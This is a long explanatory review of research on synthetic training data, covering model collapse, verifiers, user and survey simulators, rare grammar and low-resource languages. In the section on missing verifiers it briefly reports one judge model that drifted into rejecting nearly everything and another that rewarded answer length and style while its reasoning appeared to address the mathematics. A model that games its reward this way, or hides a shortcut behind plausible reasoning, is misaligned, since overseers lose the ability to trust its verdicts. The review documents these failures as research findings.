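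Suppose a model estimates a coin's chance of heads from 100 tosses, simulates 100 tosses with that estimate, and repeats. The expected number of heads in each round equals the number in the round before, so the estimate has no tendency to return to the true value. It drifts until a round comes out all heads or all tails, after which it can never change. Jangjoo and colleagues prove that this kind of drift ends in collapse whenever the relevant quantities are bounded and the model sees only its own data.

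They then added outside data to every round. In several of their examples, one outside data point per round was enough to prevent collapse, however many points the model generated itself. The model's own data doesn't systematically move it in any direction, so even a small but consistent shift towards the truth has an effect over many rounds.

A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. For a fair coin, their formula gives the long-run distribution of the estimated chance of heads. With one outside toss per round, the model keeps some variety, but the estimate is eventually equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. With 10 outside tosses per round, it is within 11 percentage points of the truth about two thirds of the time, and with 100, it is within 3.5 points about as often.

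The King's College London press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) presents one data point as enough "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues write more cautiously that the benefit of outside data "depends on the details of the model" and on where the data comes from. They also found that *regularisation*, which favours some parameter values in advance, prevented collapse in one family of models but not in another. The press release mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. But the researchers acknowledge that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and work in a very different regime.

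### Ignoring the most predictable tokens

Another approach is to change the learner's loss function, as *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025; later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*) proposed. The paper reported that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to tokens in its own output than to tokens in unfamiliar text. Its *truncated cross-entropy* therefore sets the loss to zero for any token the learner already predicts with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. The learner then trains only on less predictable tokens, which are more likely to belong to the tail of the distribution.

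They tested the method on Llama and Gemma language models with about 1 billion parameters, and separately on image generators and mixtures of bell curves. The language models went through six stages of fine-tuning. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the whole existing dataset and the researchers added one batch of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. This setup lies between replacement and accumulation because it keeps adding new human text but retains the older text only in repeatedly regenerated form.

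According to the abstract, models trained with the truncated loss can take "over 2.3× more synthetic data" before they collapse. The figure comes from a quiz on the first batch of text, which the models regenerated at every stage. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers defined failure as a score below 75%. Llama failed between the first and second generations with the ordinary loss, and after three generations with the truncated loss. The figure in the paper's conclusion is lower, at 1.7 times.

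Broader tests suggest a more modest benefit. These are average scores on grammar, everyday reasoning and recall for models trained on Wikipedia text:

| Model and loss | Human text only | After five rounds of regeneration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 65.9% | 59.4% | −6.5 |
| Llama, truncated | 67.8% | 61.1% | −6.7 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 67.6% | 60.6% | −7.0 |
| Gemma, truncated | 68.9% | 61.5% | −7.4 |

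The truncated loss gave better scores throughout, but it was already better on purely human text, and scores then fell as much with it as without it. On a second dataset that included mathematics, its lead grew from about 2 points to 2.6 with Llama and stayed at 0.8 with Gemma. The method may just be a slightly better way to fine-tune small models. The quiz is the main evidence that it slows the loss of old facts.

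The choice of threshold also matters. In a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, but one of 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. Choosing whole documents carries a similar risk. *Learning by Surprise* (Gezici and Giannotti, 2026) favours documents that the model predicts poorly, which does not require knowing who wrote them. But *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites a result by Qiao and colleagues in which selecting data sped up collapse because the selection was biased.

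### Generated pages in web crawls

Developers can also train on earlier models' output without meaning to, because people publish it online and crawlers collect it. In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection model on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, covering January 2021 to July 2026. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that a model had written or edited them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third.

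The detector's mistakes probably account for only a small part of the total. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough idea of how often it mislabels human writing. By the first half of 2026, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours educational and official sites will therefore collect a much smaller share of generated text than average.

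The statistical gap also appears in the crawl. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. A model trained on these pages without labels showing their origin will learn the higher rate as the norm.

The web as a whole resembles accumulation more than replacement, since nine in ten sampled pages still showed no significant signs of model involvement. The situation is worse for recent events, because older pages don't cover them. A developer who wants current knowledge must rely on newer pages, over a third of which may be partly or wholly generated. However, many of those generated pages still contain information that came from people, as rephrased data does.

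The generated pages also come from many different models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that most research has studied models trained on output from their own earlier versions. Another model's text may contain material absent from the learner's training data, as well as errors the learner would not have produced.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses a network of simple statistical models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses depends on whether its data can be traced back to a model without a stable source of information. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can therefore avoid collapse if its generator learned from stable sources, and a model with some good data can still collapse if the rest traces back to an unstable model.

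Pew's figures describe who wrote the pages but don't measure how useful the pages are for training. A direct test would be to train identical models on crawls from 2021 and 2026, with the same filters and number of tokens. The test would have to avoid questions about recent events, because those would favour the model trained on the newer crawl, however much of that crawl was generated.

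## Can generated data teach more than its generator's training data contained?

All of a generator's information about the world comes from its training data, so it seems that its output could never teach anything that data didn't contain, whatever prompts or sampling rules a developer uses. This is the strongest general argument for a limit on what synthetic data can teach, and information theory makes it precise.

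### The data-processing inequality

Suppose that knowledge reaches a synthetic dataset through a chain:

world → human corpus → generator → synthetic data

The *mutual information* I(A; B) is the number of bits that B reveals, on average, about A. If each link in the chain depends only on the previous one and on chance, the *data-processing inequality* guarantees that

I(world; synthetic data) ≤ I(world; generator) ≤ I(world; corpus)

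For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that ring ouzels nest in a certain valley. The corpus contains one statement about this, which has a 90% chance of being right, so the corpus holds 0.53 bits of information about whether they nest there. The generator repeats that statement in 90% of its sentences on the subject and contradicts it in the rest. A single generated sentence is then right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A learner that reads a million such sentences can tell from the majority what the corpus stated, which gives it 0.53 bits and 90% accuracy, but it can't exceed that by reading more of them.

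Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. If X is what the model should learn and Z_t is the model in generation t, then

I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

The random numbers used in sampling have no connection with X, so they make the output more varied but cannot raise this limit. The inequality allows the information to stay the same, so it does not by itself imply collapse, which Li and colleagues call the predicted outcome of such a loop. They acknowledge that the decline comes from finite samples and imperfect training.

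The theorem is correct, so the argument can fail only where real training departs from its premises. The theorem assumes that no information about the world enters after the corpus, but many developers check generated answers, and a check can add information. It counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could work out from the data, which is more than any real learner can. It compares the synthetic data with the whole corpus, but a learner may have absorbed only part of what it read, which is why rewriting a corpus can help. Finally, it limits information about the world, which is different from the ability to do a task.

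### Knowledge that takes work to extract

The greatest common divisor of 210 and 140 follows from the two numbers, so in information theory the answer adds no information for someone who has the question. Likewise, a list of axioms implies every theorem that people can prove from it, so a library of those proofs contains no more information than the list. But the library is far more useful to anyone who cannot work out all the proofs alone.

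Generated data can teach a skill that its generator lacks. A program that can only multiply can pick the primes 47 and 53, multiply them and write "2,491 = 47 × 53". A learner that has to predict the factors from the product must learn to factorise, which is much harder than multiplying.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point with a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever about murder mysteries. An author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the name on the last page must infer it from the clues. They tested the idea with a program that generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities. To predict the symbols, a model that saw only part of the table learned to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, which the program never had to do. Reproducing a generator's distribution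 may therefore take more skill than writing the text did.

Self-play is the best-known example of learning from derived data. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, began with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself, used the results to improve its choice of moves, and repeated this until it was stronger than any human player. The trained network holds megabytes of information, although the rules of chess fit on a page. Yet classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules and the short learning program determine the result, apart from random numbers.

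### Information for a learner with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, *epiplexity*, for the structure that such a learner can extract from data. It starts from a description of the data in two parts. One part is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and the other is the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data using those probabilities. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises the total length

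|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where X is the data, |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of extra bits. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The extra bits that remain with that program are the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), which measures how random the data still looks to a learner with that much time.

A million coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program describes them better than a very short one that treats all sequences as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Human text has much more epiplexity, since a good predictor has to encode grammar, facts and patterns of argument.

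Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, the area is half of 2 × 1 billion, or a billion bits. A stricter method usually gives values several times smaller but tends to rank datasets in a similar order.

Unlike mutual information, epiplexity can increase when a program transforms data. Finzi and colleagues showed this with *cellular automata*, in this case rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced regular patterns that the models learned almost at once, and rule 30 produced output they could not predict. With rule 54, the loss kept falling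 slowly, a sign of high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and took the same computing to run, so neither the size of a generating program nor the computing spent on it determines how much a model can learn from its output.

The order of the data also affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, placing the final position either before or after the moves. Both versions contain the same information, but putting the position first made the moves harder to predict and raised epiplexity. Models trained on that version were later better at judging which side had the advantage in a position, though they were no better at chess puzzles.

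Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn from data, whether or not it is useful. A model could learn a lot about rule 54 without getting any better at answering questions about birds. The mathematical guarantees are also weak. Finzi and colleagues prove that for some data of length n, epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n, which they describe as very modest. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

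Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), who are sceptical of self-improvement, accept in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that different procedures can make different parts of the same information accessible when resources are finite. But they argue that training a model only to copy its own distribution gives no reason to expect improvement. A perfect copy would leave the model unchanged, and copying errors could make it better or worse. Improvement requires a criterion other than agreement with the current model, such as an experimental result or a proof check.

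Computation also cannot supply facts that the corpus does not imply. A model might guess what ring ouzels eat from the diets of other thrushes, but it cannot confirm that guess by reasoning alone.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier can bring new information into the chain. Let D be the corpus and S the verifier's verdicts. Li and colleagues show that the limit for a learner Z then becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

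The last term is the information about X that the verdicts add to what was already in the corpus. In the nesting example, a birdwatcher who visits the valley can reject the generated sentences that are wrong, and the learner's accuracy can then exceed 90%.

This formula describes a proof checker less well. The checker's verdicts follow from the rules of logic, so in the strict sense they add no information to a corpus that already includes those rules. They are useful because deriving them takes computation, as with the chess results in self-play. An experiment or a human judgement can add information in the strict sense.

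Even an imperfect verifier can greatly improve a dataset. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 190 of the 200 correct ones and 40 of the 800 wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 83% correct. In general, this checker multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 95/5, or 19, so the result depends heavily on the generator's success rate:

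| Generator's success rate | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 99% |
| 20% | 23% | 83% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |

But filtering also shifts the data towards easy problems. Suppose a generator solves 90% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones, and attempts equal numbers of each, once per problem. Even a perfect checker would accept 18 solutions to easy problems for every one to a hard problem. With the imperfect checker, half of the accepted solutions to hard problems would also be wrong. Verification can therefore make the data more accurate overall while reducing the share of hard problems.

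A developer can compensate by making more attempts at the hard problems. A correct solution to a hard problem takes 20 attempts on average, compared with 1.1 for an easy one. If training on the accepted solutions then raises the success rate on hard problems from 5% to 20%, the next round needs only a quarter as many attempts per correct solution, and the share of accepted solutions that are correct rises from 50% to 83%. Repeated training on checked solutions can therefore take a model well beyond its starting point, although the process cannot start on a problem that the generator never solves.

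### How good must the verifier be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answer this question for a simple learner that sorts items into two classes. The generator labels a share p of the items wrongly. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on whether p is above or below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

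The learner classifies everything correctly if the generator's error rate p is below p*, and everything incorrectly if p is above it. At p*, the verifier accepts equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. For the verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, p* is 0.95, so the learner can succeed even if the generator is wrong 94% of the time. Without a verifier, p* is 0.5.

This result is much more hopeful than the one in *Strong Model Collapse*, by an overlapping team, where a fixed share of generated data always leaves some error. The results differ partly because this learner only has to choose between two classes, so small errors in its weights need not change its answers. The same errors would change the output of a learner that predicts a number.

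Feng and colleagues also tested verification on a harder task. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values. The model's first answer was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, so the model's own probabilities did not reliably identify the correct answers it produced.

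They then trained new models on the generator's first answers. Without a verifier, even 10 million answers, 50 times the generator's training set, produced a model worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new models began to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65. That corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones, so only about a third of the training answers were correct. According to the theory, p* would have had to be about 0.8, the generator's error rate. Perhaps a weaker verifier was enough because many wrong answers were near misses that still taught the model something.

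In a test on real text, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They selected the eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on this selection scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. However, the test score measured the same word overlap used to select the summaries. The selection also relied on human summaries that the generator had never seen, so the extra information came from people.

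Feng and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was not a better verifier. Using it to select from Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as selecting at random, while training on the summaries that Llama-2 itself selected produced a model that outperformed the Llama-2 generator. These results were predicted by p*, which the researchers could measure before training. They suggest that a model may select summaries that are easy for it to learn from. Llama-2 could also choose from many articles outside its training set, and these articles added new information.

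### When training repeats the verifier's mistakes

Small errors in the verifier matter more over repeated rounds of retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* proves that, in linear regression, a model retrained on verified output eventually converges on the centre of the range that the verifier accepts. Suppose the true weight is 2 but the verifier's range is centred on 2.1. A model that starts at 3 will improve for many rounds and then stop near 2.1, while one that starts at 2.02 will get worse as it moves towards 2.1. A stricter verifier only speeds up this convergence.

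The paper also reports an experiment in which an image generator had trained on only 500 handwritten digits and the verifier on 60,000. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images and retrained on the 10% that the verifier rated most realistic. At the end, its best score on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better) was 21.2. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6.

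In this case, generated data taught a model more than its generator's training data contained. The extra information came from the 60,000 images the verifier had trained on, and it reached the generator only through the verifier's choices. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse.

The same pattern appeared when a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, trained for 15 rounds on its own news summaries. Its scores rose and then levelled off when the researchers kept only the summaries closest to the human versions. Without selection, its scores fluctuated around the starting level.

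### Learning from unprompted text without a verifier

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, a study published in May 2026, tested whether a model could improve without a verifier. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, with only the marker that opens a document and sampled about 5 million tokens at three temperatures with no cutoff. They then trained the same model on this text for 40 passes. For comparison, they trained another copy on an equal amount of human text from a public collection.

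Training on its own text improved the model's scores on reasoning, mathematics and code. The gains on two reasoning tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, lasted to the end of training. On the GSM8K mathematics test, text sampled at a temperature of 1.25 produced a sharp early gain that faded towards the starting level. Lower temperatures gave smaller but steadier gains. The human text did not help with mathematics and made the model worse at code.

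The result depended on the model. With the same procedure, LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve in mathematics and got worse at code, though it improved a little on some multiple-choice tests. The researchers conclude that this kind of training strengthens abilities a model already has but does not fully use. They did not test this explanation directly, and they studied only a few small models.

These gains do not conflict with the data-processing inequality, because a test score does not measure how much information a model has about the world. For example, the researchers also trained the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, another family of open models, on its own text. The number of passages they could get it to reproduce word for word from its text sources then fell from about 540 to 34. The model had lost some information about its training text, but its score on ARC-Challenge rose by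 about 2.5 points.

To benefit from the temporary gain on GSM8K, a developer must stop training at the right moment, which requires a test with known answers. The choice of when to stop therefore brings in outside information.

### A proof that no human text contained

Results in mathematics show that AI agents can go beyond what exists on the internet, something Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 they were "not very good" at. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, which means that some polynomials in a natural class cannot be calculated efficiently using only additions and multiplications. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model proved the conjecture in November 2026.

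The model found the argument, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the advance went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques, according to a Chinese news report, 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

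Nobody had written down a proof of the conjecture before, so the model cannot have copied one from its training text. The proof follows from axioms that the model's training text surely included, so in the strict sense it contains no new information. But the proof shows how much a system can get from human text with enough computation and a way to check the result. A later model that trains on this generated proof will learn something that no person had written down.

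It is unclear how much synthetic training data contributed to the proof, because Anthropic has not fully disclosed how it trained the model. The training may have combined human text, generated text, human feedback and reinforcement learning on checked problems. The computing power used for the search may also have mattered. The result is strong evidence that systems built on human text can go beyond that text, but it cannot be attributed to synthetic data alone.

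### What happens where no reliable verifier exists?

Li and colleagues regard checking as the bottleneck for synthetic data. They argue that progress is fastest in mathematics and code because reliable verifiers are readily available there. For creative writing or difficult safety questions, developers rely on human ratings or another model, which may make mistakes or change over time.

One paper describes a model trained to judge whether replies met a user's requirements. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements itself and then trained on its own earlier verdicts. It became stricter with every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies it judged had not changed. Its criticisms looked plausible at each stage, so nobody could have spotted the problem by reading them one at a time.

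Another of their judges learned to recognise length and style rather than correctness. All the correct solutions in its training data came from one family of models, which wrote long answers, and all the incorrect ones came from a family that wrote short answers. The judge's training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning still appeared to deal with the mathematics. Accuracy began to improve again once the researchers balanced the sources.

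Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 replies 16 times each against lists of requirements, and it gave the same verdicts every time for only 24% of the replies. Training with this judge still worked well, which they attribute to random errors cancelling out over many examples. A consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, would not cancel out.

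Asking a model to correct itself has so far been a poor substitute for a verifier. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that repeated self-revision usually stops helping after a few rounds, and that models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is. Zenil and colleagues note that if one family of models supplies both the answers and the judgements, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with each other more.

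A developer without a verifier can still add human data in every round. Zenil and colleagues point out that the share of human data can shrink towards zero and still correct a model completely over time. Suppose the first round closes half the gap between a model's distribution and the true one, the second closes a third of the remaining gap, the third closes a quarter, and so on. After 99 rounds, only 1% of the original gap remains, although human data had a weight of only 1% in the last round. This calculation leaves out the new errors that real training would introduce in each round.

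Skills learned in fields with good verifiers may also carry over to fields without them. Li and colleagues cite a judge that trained only on whether mathematical answers were correct but also worked well for code, logic and general reasoning. However, most questions in those fields have answers that someone can check, whereas short stories do not. A generator that trains repeatedly on the stories one model scores highly will probably move towards that kind of story, whether or not readers like it.

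## Which abilities need the variety that generated text lacks?

The harm from a narrow range of training text depends on what the model is used for. Suppose 60% of birdwatchers prefer spring and 40% prefer autumn. A model that always predicts "spring" for an unknown birdwatcher is right 60% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy. A model that predicts each season in the human proportions is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. But a researcher who used the first model to study birdwatchers would conclude that nobody prefers autumn.

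For a mathematics problem with one correct answer, an ideal model puts all its probability on that answer. Variety helps only in finding it, because fifty identical attempts are no better than one. Karpathy's remark that most tasks do not demand diversity fits tasks like this. In other tasks, a model must reproduce the variation in human behaviour, so losing variety is itself an error.

### Simulating people's replies

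A *user simulator* is a model that predicts how a particular person would respond to something, such as a news story or a chatbot's answer. Developers hope to use simulators to test products and policies before real people see them. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained at Stanford on real responses, after an attempt with synthetic ones. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* (Wu and Khatua) describes the synthetic attempt, which took about a month.

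One example is a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics are ruining your life. A model simply asked to comment gave a balanced reply, saying that social media is fine if you use it consciously but can otherwise ruin your peace of mind. With a more careful prompt, the model picked a side, but it gave much the same reasons over many attempts. Real users also mocked the post, replied emotionally or analysed why Reddit was becoming political. One disagreed with the post, saying that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

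Wu and Khatua then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement learning method. The reward, which measured how close in meaning the model's reply was to the reference reply, rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data.

This result shows that generated replies are easier to imitate, but not that they are worse to learn from. Wu and Khatua think the first model's gains would probably not carry over to real users, but they report no test of it on real replies. The second model hardly improved, even though it trained on real replies.

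Wu and Khatua also checked how predictable the replies were to another model, Qwen3-8B. Replies from GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while human replies were less predictable and much more spread out. They suggest that different models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world. Post-training may be a simpler explanation, since both models had been tuned as assistants.

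Training on human data did not by itself make a model better at simulating people. Wu and colleagues collected 216,000 public responses from 26,000 people and had a judge model score how well each simulated reply matched the real one. The untrained model averaged 9.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the human replies lowered this to 6.5%, because the model picked up people's tone but often expressed the opposite opinion. Training the model to also infer a person's stance, emotions and goals raised the score to 13.2%. That is still low, so missing variety in the training data is only part of what makes people hard to simulate.

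### When lost variance is the error

Some social scientists use models to stand in for survey respondents. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas et al., 2026) tested this on a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. GPT-4.1 was given the profile of each of 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025, along with that person's answers to 258 questions, and then answered 22 questions planned for 2026. The predictions were registered before anyone had answered the new survey, so the model could not have memorised the results.

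The simulated answers varied too little. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average variance was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the 1,161 people who later took part. The distributions differed detectably on 20 of the 22 questions, and some differences were very large:

| Answer | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Walks "a few times a week" | 85% | 16% |
| Would "stay in your current home" | 75% | 30% |
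| Knows nothing about the Homeland neighbourhood (an additional question) | 4% | 56% |

The number of respondents a survey needs for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who relied on the simulated figure would recruit 40% too few people.

Part of the loss probably comes from the sampling temperature of 0.3. At that setting, a model that assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers will produce them about 79% and 21% of the time. Fine-tuning on an earlier survey helped the model predict which questions would divide people most, but the answers still varied too little.

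The same simulated answers were good enough for ranking the questions. Bafna and colleagues ranked them by average answer, and the correlation between the simulated and real rankings was 0.71. When the questions were ranked by the difference between city and county residents, the correlation was 0.88, the same as between two random halves of the real sample. A researcher could use the simulated answers to choose which questions to ask, but not to estimate what percentage of people walk to work.

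Other studies found a similar pattern. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with people in a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles under 12 promotional offers. The models reproduced average preferences fairly well but missed the variation in how many packets people bought, including the tail of the distribution. A shop that used the simulation to plan its stock might be unprepared for the few customers who buy a great many. The Pew Research Center, which has run its own simulations, reports that AI estimates understate disagreement in public opinion.

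A set of answers can lack variety even when each answer covers several themes. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people and models how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical model answer mentioned four themes and the typical human answer mentioned one, yet the model answers were more alike in meaning, scoring 0.535 on a similarity scale against 0.347 for the human answers. About 30% of people wanted their data deleted, a preference that appeared in 11% of model answers. The model answers were more than twice as long, which may explain some of their similarity.

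In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents gave more varied answers about retirement when the model had a real person's survey answers as well as demographic details. Simulated answers may also understate what models have learned about the spread of opinion. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe a group's distribution of answers better than they simulate it.

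### Teaching rare grammar with generated text

A developer can also use a generator to produce more examples of what is rare, which could speed up learning according to the theory in *A Tale of Tails*. Renduchintala and Bhatia tried this with English grammar in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (April 2026).

The BLiMP benchmark has 67 types of sentence pair, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. A GPT-2 Small model trained on 100 million tokens of web text scored below that on nine types.

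For each of the nine, the researchers replaced 1% of the web text with documents from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and trained a new GPT-2. They gave the generator a template for the construction and asked for a natural document in a random genre that included it. The million generated tokens contained only about 3,000 target sentences. As a control, another model trained on 1% generated text that did not target any construction. The table shows the results, with an invented example of each construction:

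| Construction | Web text only | 1% untargeted | 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's herself that Anna blamed | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Only guides who visitors had trusted have ever returned | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| Anna has seen which bird? | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Which birds has Anna seen and Tom drawn? | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| Who did Anna's leaving Tom annoy? | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
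| Every guest was there eating | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| Has Anna ever sung? | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| Anna knew what the man that left had taken | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| The rangers who met Anna blamed themselves | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight scores rose, but the model clearly learned only the first four constructions. Two of the other scores reached about the level of guessing, and two stayed below it. The score for the last construction did not improve. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the nearby noun ("Anna") distracts the model from the word that "themselves" refers to.

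For the first construction, about 30 targeted synthetic sentences raised the small model's score from 37.2% to 72.3%. A hundred times as much web text had left it at 36.2%, and Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

Some of the other gains are harder to interpret. The score for the "Only guides" construction rose to 45.4% when the generated text targeted a different construction, "Every guest was there eating". This was about half the gain from text that targeted "Only guides" directly. The untargeted text lowered one score by 11 points, so smaller changes may partly reflect chance. The training sentences also followed the same templates as the test, so a model could learn a template without learning the general rule. Renduchintala and Bhatia found that overall grammar scores generally held steady or rose slightly.

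### Rare facts and honest uncertainty

Rewriting a document preserves many but not all of its rare facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, measured the loss in both the rewritten data and the model trained on it. Two standard ways of rewriting Wikipedia articles kept 73% and 77% of the articles' facts. The generator often left out minor people and rows of tables, or reduced an exact date to a year. In articles with at least 100 facts, the two methods kept only 61% and 67%.

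Their remedy was to extract the facts first. A model listed individual facts from each article, checked them against the source and wrote passages around each one it kept. This raised coverage to 85%. They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text and tested it with questions about people, places and things of varying popularity:

| Monthly page views | Before | After standard rewriting (WRAP) | After fact-by-fact writing |
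|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 100–1,000 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 19.6% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.9% |

The new method helped most with less popular subjects and made little difference for famous ones. Both better coverage and more varied presentation contributed, and variety mattered at least as much. With only questions and answers, keeping all the facts instead of half raised the overall score from 24.8% to 27.0%. Adding other forms of text raised it to 29.8%.

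Neither kind of rewriting can supply a fact that the sources lack. When the largest model in *It's All Training* described subjects from its source articles, 82% of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 62% for subjects outside them. A model trained on web text, with a similar number of active parameters, was right 81% of the time on the outside subjects. The first model's weaker knowledge of those subjects comes from the choice of sources.

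The SYNTH model did often decline to describe subjects outside its sources. It declined 67% of them, compared with 20% of the subjects in its sources, while the web-trained model declined only 7% of the outside subjects. To prepare the model for such cases, the researchers had designed a fifth of the generated questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Developers can therefore use generated text to teach a model to decline when it lacks the facts.

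*Calibration* is more demanding, because a model's confidence has to match how often it is right. SYNTH's worked reasoning includes symbols for certainty and doubt. In the largest model, an average of 50% of claims had support when symbols of certainty dominated, compared with 41% when symbols of doubt did. In the smallest model, the average was 17% in both cases. The symbols therefore carry only a little information in larger models.

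Narrow training text could also make a learner overconfident. If people's answers split 60 to 40 and the generator's split 79 to 21, a learner that reproduces the generator's text will be too sure of the more common answer. This harm is only presumed from the arithmetic, because the SYNTH experiments did not test for it.

### Small languages, dialects and stories

For languages with little written text, the generator may be the main obstacle. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to write in six Southeast Asian languages. When the prompt only asked for text in Hitu, a language of Indonesia, 84% of the words in the output were not in a Hitu dictionary. When the prompt included dictionary words and three examples by a native speaker, the share fell to 6%.

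The 6% figure makes the method look better than it is, because the prompt supplied words from the same dictionary that the researchers used for scoring. But human ratings of fluency also improved, from 1.8 to 3.4 out of 5 for five-word sentences. For Javanese paragraphs, adding the dictionary lowered the fluency rating from 4.4 to 3.8. The dictionary mainly covered the Yogyakarta dialect, and an annotator who spoke another dialect found some of the words unfamiliar. Sinanta and colleagues did not train a model on the generated text, so these results describe only the text itself.

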